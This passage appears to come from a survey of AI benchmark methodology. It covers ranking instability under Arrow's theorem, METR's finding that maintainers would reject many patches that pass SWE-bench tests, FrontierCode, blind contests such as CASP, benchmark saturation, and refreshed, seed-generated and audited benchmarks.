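Another option is to use only the order of the models on each task. HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, ranks models by *mean win rate*, the share of comparisons a model wins across all opponents and tasks. With m models, n tasks and r_ik for the rank of model i on task k, it is

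w_i = (1/mn) · Σ_j Σ_k 1[r_ik < r_jk],

where the bracket counts 1 if model i ranks above model j on task k and 0 otherwise. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that new models can change this ranking too. In their example, models P, Q and R compete on nine tasks, and then S joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
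|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

P and Q are tied at ten wins each before S is added to the comparison. Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on six, so Q moves ahead by 19 wins to 16, even though neither P nor Q has changed. (The paper gives P 17 wins, but its orderings produce 16.)

They trace the problem to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If the tasks can rank the models in any order, no method that uses only those rankings can always meet all three of these conditions: no single task decides the whole result, a model that beats another on every task ranks above it, and the order of two models does not depend on which other models are included.

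The theorem shows only that an overall ranking can be unstable, so Zhang and Hardt measured the instability of 18 existing benchmarks. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking moved after changes that should not matter, such as adding weaker models or adding random errors to the labels of some tasks. Varied tasks make a benchmark better evidence of general ability but make its overall ranking less stable. At the other extreme, a benchmark that repeats one task many times is perfectly stable but gives no evidence about other abilities.

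Rankings that combine several metrics have the same weakness. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 language models on MMLU's history questions by accuracy, speed and length of answer, and averaged the three ranks. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than any of them. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed. Claude fell from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

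Comparing two models at a time, and preferring the one that wins on more metrics, keeps other models from affecting the result. But the results can form a cycle. On MMLU's logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that circular rankings cannot arise if the models can be lined up so that each metric has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. In their tests on MMLU, this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Organisers can check for this condition before they publish a single ranking.

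### Passing the tests and getting the change accepted

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether a score of, for example, 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that an agent can resolve 60% of the issues in real software projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, all now superseded. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

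Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%, for example. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

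Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

Valid fixes can also fail the tests because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one specific change. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so it may have understated the share of patches they would accept. But when maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

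METR's study supports the conclusion that a test score overstates how many changes a project would accept without further work. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

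FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to close this gap by scoring patches against maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. For each task, a maintainer lists the requirements a patch must meet to be accepted, along with less important signs of quality. Tests check some requirements, and language models judge others, such as readability. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

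In one task, the agent must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so the patch would pass a test of behaviour. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The patch failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function essential.

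Opus 4.8 had the best score at the time, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures are slightly high because Cognition ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and published the best result. In October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on this version, the highest score in its comparison. This score can't be compared with Opus 4.8's because the two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark.

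A written list of requirements is easier to apply consistently than a fresh review, but it records the standards of particular maintainers. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes far fewer marking errors than SWE-Bench Pro. They do not report how often maintainers accepted passing patches when reviewing them directly, which METR checked for SWE-bench Verified.

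## Which benchmark designs protect replicability?

A benchmark that never changes is the easiest to reproduce, because any group can download the same questions years later and score answers with the same program. But developers can download the questions too, and so can the programs that collect web text for training language models. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, see a basic conflict between keeping a test reproducible and keeping it from leaking. Their rule of thumb for generative AI is that a test has leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. If researchers have to choose, Sculley and colleagues prefer a test they can trust to one that others can rerun.

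Designers have tried several compromises:

| Design | Can another group run the same test? | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public questions | Yes | Differences in data and scoring | Developers can tune to the questions or train on them |
| Hidden questions, outside scorer | Only through the scorer | Tuning, and publishing the best of many runs | Everyone has to trust the scorer |
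| Questions whose answers nobody has published yet | Yes, but it is a blind test only once | Tuning and contamination | Slow, with few questions |
| Regularly refreshed questions | Only on old releases | Contamination | Scores from different dates are not comparable |
| Questions generated from a seed | Yes, with the same seed | Memorised answers | Artificial problems |
| Audit trail for an existing benchmark | Yes, if the questions are public | Hidden flaws | Reviewers' time |

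### Hidden questions and an outside scorer

Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reject scores that researchers measure themselves in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*. A researcher who has the test data can retrain a neural network with different random seeds until one gives a good score, then publish only that score.

They propose a common task framework in which an independent referee scores everyone's predictions against hidden data. The first tasks use two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Each method gets twelve scores: two for forecasting from clean data, four for noisy data, four for limited data and two for systems with parameter values that were not in the training data. A short-range forecast scores

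E = 100 × (1 − ‖predicted − true‖ / ‖true‖),

where the bars measure the overall size of a set of numbers. A perfect forecast gets 100, a forecast of all zeros gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Their results for one of the systems show why they wanted both the referee and the twelve scores. Reservoir computing averaged 54.9, behind a recurrent network (LSTM) at 64.5, although it scored 99.9 on short-range forecasts from clean data. Its long-range forecasts from noisy data averaged −33.5, with a standard deviation of 70.4. Publishing only the best of several such runs could make the method look far better than it is.

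So far, this is evidence that the problem exists, but not that the solution works. When the paper appeared, the planned Kaggle contest, with real sea temperatures and a fully withheld test set, had no launch date, and users could still score methods on their own computers.

Hidden questions protect less when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the scorer has to send the company the questions and trust it not to keep them. Other researchers also cannot rerun a test whose questions are hidden. Sculley and colleagues describe a partial remedy in the FACTS Grounding benchmark, which publishes half of its questions. Others can rerun that half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half has probably trained on the public questions.

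An outside scorer who publishes every exact result also gives developers something to tune to, which is why the Ladder reports only clear improvements.

### Competitions

Sculley and colleagues argue that the field should treat contests as its most rigorous form of testing. All teams receive a new task at the same time, so no model has been exposed to it before and the results are comparable. In some contests, Kaggle runs the submitted programs on isolated computers without internet access, so competitors never see the hidden data. Many independent teams also try similar ideas with their own code, and when several succeed with the same method, their results are a kind of replication.

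The best-protected contests use answers that teams cannot look up, because nobody has published them or because they do not exist yet:

- In **CAFA 5**, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet worked out. The organisers scored the predictions months later, against newly published findings.
- In the **AI Mathematical Olympiad**, mathematicians wrote new problems for the contest.
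- In the **Konwinski Prize**, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software issues that people had reported in the meantime.

Test answers can leak even when organisers withhold the labels. In one Kaggle contest, teams had to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps on them, so teams could work out the answers from the timestamps. The artificial signals also came from code with lower numerical precision than the real recordings, and this tiny difference was enough to identify them.

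There is fairly good evidence that contests produce little overfitting, since Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests usually differed little. There is less evidence on whether winning methods work elsewhere. Sculley and colleagues mention a contest on predicting how fast RNA vaccines degrade, in which teams improved on the best existing method by 25% in four weeks. The winning methods also worked on much longer molecules than the contest used. But this is one favourable case, and their paper comes from Kaggle, which Google owns.

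Running a contest on isolated computers also excludes any model that its company offers only as an online service. A model released a year after the contest cannot enter on the same terms, because its training data may include the problems and the winners' solutions.

### Predicting proteins before anyone publishes them

The longest-running contest of this kind is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to compute that shape from the amino acid sequence. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to determine by experiment. The organisers publish the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures while no database yet contains the experimental ones. Independent assessors then compare the two.

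CASP (2026) sets out the rules for the latest round. Groups received sequences between late April and the end of July, had until the end of August to submit, and saw the results only in late November, so they could not tune their methods to the scores during the round. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge. Groups must describe their method in writing to receive recognition or give a talk at the conference. If assessors introduce a new measure, they also apply the previous round's measures where possible, so that readers can see the effect of the change.

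The same procedure has confirmed one large claim and contradicted another. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) recalls that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, often predicted the structures of single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. Some researchers later claimed that deep learning had also solved the structures of RNA and DNA. In the 2024 round and a Kaggle contest, however, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both approaches failed badly when no similar structure was already known.

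This design depends on a lot of donated work. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratories in 15 countries offered 103 unpublished structures for the 2024 round. The 110 competing groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions, but some categories had few targets. Only eight targets were complexes with antibodies or similar molecules, too few to show firmly which method predicts them best. Funding is also a weak point. The forum user boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind, whose methods CASP tests, would fund about 12 months of CASP's work.

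Each CASP round uses new proteins, which makes progress over time hard to measure. Predictions of protein complexes improved between 2022 and 2024, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that the 2024 set may have been slightly easier. To address this, CASP runs known methods on the new proteins. In 2024, AlphaFold3 and the older AlphaFold2 had the same median score on single proteins, but AlphaFold2 scored more than ten points lower (out of 100) on seven of the targets. This comparison is sound however hard the round was, because both methods were run on the same proteins.

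A method can win a blind test and still be hard to repeat. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for China's Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round of an international protein structure prediction contest. The team's system combines several prediction programs, picks the best of their structures, and relies on one of the world's fastest classes of supercomputer. Few groups could rerun it at that scale from a written description.

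Most AI benchmarks lack the conditions that make CASP work:

- **Unknown answers.** Somebody usually writes a benchmark question and its answer together, so the answer can leak before the test.
- **A free supply of new questions.** Laboratories determine protein structures for their own research. Benchmark designers often have to pay experts for every question.
- **A common deadline.** Companies can test a model whenever they like, as often as they like, and choose which result to announce.
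- **Judges who do not compete.** OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and also reported its own models' scores on it.

CAFA 5 and the Konwinski Prize supply the first three, so AI research can copy much of the design in areas where new answers keep appearing. Nobody has found an equivalent source of new answers for abilities such as giving good advice.

### Does secrecy keep a benchmark useful?

Even a fresh, blind test can reach *saturation*, the point at which it no longer distinguishes the best methods. CASP scores for single proteins hardly rose in 2024, because most predictions already agreed with experiment about as closely as the measurements allow. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models and concluded that keeping test data private does not prevent it.

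They chose benchmarks mainly from the reports that large developers publish with their models, and required up-to-date leaderboard results. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. With n for the number of test questions, their index is

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

An index near 1 means that the top five scores are too close to separate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

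The number of saturated benchmarks depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. The ordinary formula divides by n, but the researchers divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. The ordinary formula would give MATH-500 an index of 0.14, which they class as low. When they tried that formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The ordinary formula lowers every index, so the number of saturated benchmarks could only fall.

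The evidence about secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Counting saturated benchmarks could therefore hardly have shown a benefit from secrecy, even if one exists. The study also observed each benchmark at only one point in time, so it did not measure how fast private or public benchmarks saturate.

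Akhtar and colleagues found that age and the number of questions predicted saturation best. The effect of the number of questions is partly built in, since the formula for saturation includes it. The effect of age was modest, and the trend was not statistically significant. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

Saturation also differs from overfitting, which can be detected only with fresh data that the index does not use. Five models may all score 99% because they have mastered the subject, because they have memorised the answers, or because the test is too short to separate them. A badly contaminated benchmark can have a low index if some developers trained on the answers and others did not. Secrecy may still prevent contamination even if it does nothing to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge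 that saturation is good news when models have mastered the task and the test is valid.

### Refreshed questions

LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, regularly replaces old questions with new ones based on recent sources, such as new articles. A model cannot have memorised an article published after its training ended. The newest questions stay private for a while before becoming public. A program scores the answers against known solutions, so no model or person has to judge them.

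LiveCodeBench does something similar with programming problems and, as Ganhotra notes, records when each one appeared, so researchers can test a model using only problems published after its training ended. But a fair comparison of several models can use only problems published after the last of them finished training, which may leave few.

According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, each release fixes the tasks and the scoring rules, so scores within a release are comparable. Scores from different releases can't be compared directly, because the questions may differ in difficulty. If model A got 60% on the June release and model B gets 64% on the December release, but the December questions are five points easier, A is the better model. Testing B on the June questions isn't a reliable comparison, because they are public by now and B may have trained on them. Someone has to run A on the December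 questions, as CASP does with older methods. That works only while A is still available, which may not be long, as Sarkar found.

Old releases remain useful for checking old results. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, the British government's evaluation code, lets users choose a release by date. It also warns that data updates might break the code, for instance if a new type of task needs new scoring.

Sculley and colleagues add that refreshing questions is expensive, that many fields have no steady source of new ones, and that even very recent material from the public web may leak into training.

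Refreshing a benchmark does less harm when the organisers document each change. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the game-based benchmark began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second best, and raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human standard. The same performance could therefore earn a different score after that date. The changelog also lists the old and new version codes of the games that changed. Meta-World's users had no such record when its rewards changed.

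### Questions generated from a seed

A benchmark generator can reproduce an old test exactly and also supply unlimited new ones. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) generates imitation research projects, each with folders, data files and questions about the data. Seed 118, for example, always produces the same project, a study of fermentation.

The generator works from the general to the particular:

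1. It draws a subject from a list of 780 subdomains of science.
2. A small language model writes a project title, hypotheses and variables.
3. The same model designs the folders, chooses a probability distribution for each independent variable, and writes a formula for each dependent one.
4. The program turns each file's name into a new seed and uses it to fill the file with numbers.
5. A second program writes questions. It knows how the data arose, so it can compute the exact answers and also write questions that the data cannot answer.

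Since the files can be rebuilt at any time, nobody has to store or distribute them. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 49.2% of 500 sampled questions correctly.

Using ACM's definitions, Bentham and Srikumar claim exact reproducibility for the projects, questions and answers if another group uses the same software versions and hardware. They claim only partial reproducibility for the models' scores, because companies can change a hosted model. They do not claim replicability, but they hope their code and seeds will make it possible.

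A second group's score could differ from the paper's if the group used different wording or different seeds. Three language models reworded the questions to sound more natural, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7% on the original wording, 41.9% on one model's rewording and 27.8% on another's. Some of the reworded questions were less clear, so a group has to copy the wording as well as the seed. New seeds would add sampling error because they change the questions. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, which makes a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. The paper gives ±0.2, which is far too narrow if the interval is meant to cover the choice of questions.

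Developers can practise on fixed seeds, just as they can on fixed questions. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing new seeds after developers submit their models, much as Whiteson and colleagues drew new environments for each test. Developers can still study the generator. Bentham and Srikumar warn that generated data may contain regularities that models can exploit, and that a high score would not show broad scientific ability. The projects looked plausible in a check with 19 experts, but the experts covered only six of the 22 scientific fields.

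### Audit trails and retirement

Organisers can also leave a benchmark as it is and publish its known faults. Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would also report a score on that part.

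The second score needs a label for each task showing whether it is broken. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish such labels when it audited SWE-bench Pro. Suppose a model solves 500 of the 731 public tasks, or 68.4%, and reviewers have marked 200 tasks as broken. If the model solved 90 of the broken tasks, its score on the other 531 is 410/531, or 77.2%. If it solved 150, its score is 350/531, or 65.9%. Without the labels, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which score is closer to the correct one.

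Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. Such a test may be free of contamination, but outsiders cannot reproduce the score or judge what it measures.

An audit trail takes reviewers' time and does not remove memorised answers from a model. It also relies on the honesty of whoever writes it. Ganhotra offers no evidence that buyers would read it. The argument for it is based on SWE-bench Verified, whose flaws affected scores for a year and a half before OpenAI stopped reporting those scores.

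Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide before release when they will revise, extend or retire a benchmark, for example once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. The frozen version of a retired benchmark should stay available, because researchers still need it to check the results that earlier papers reported.
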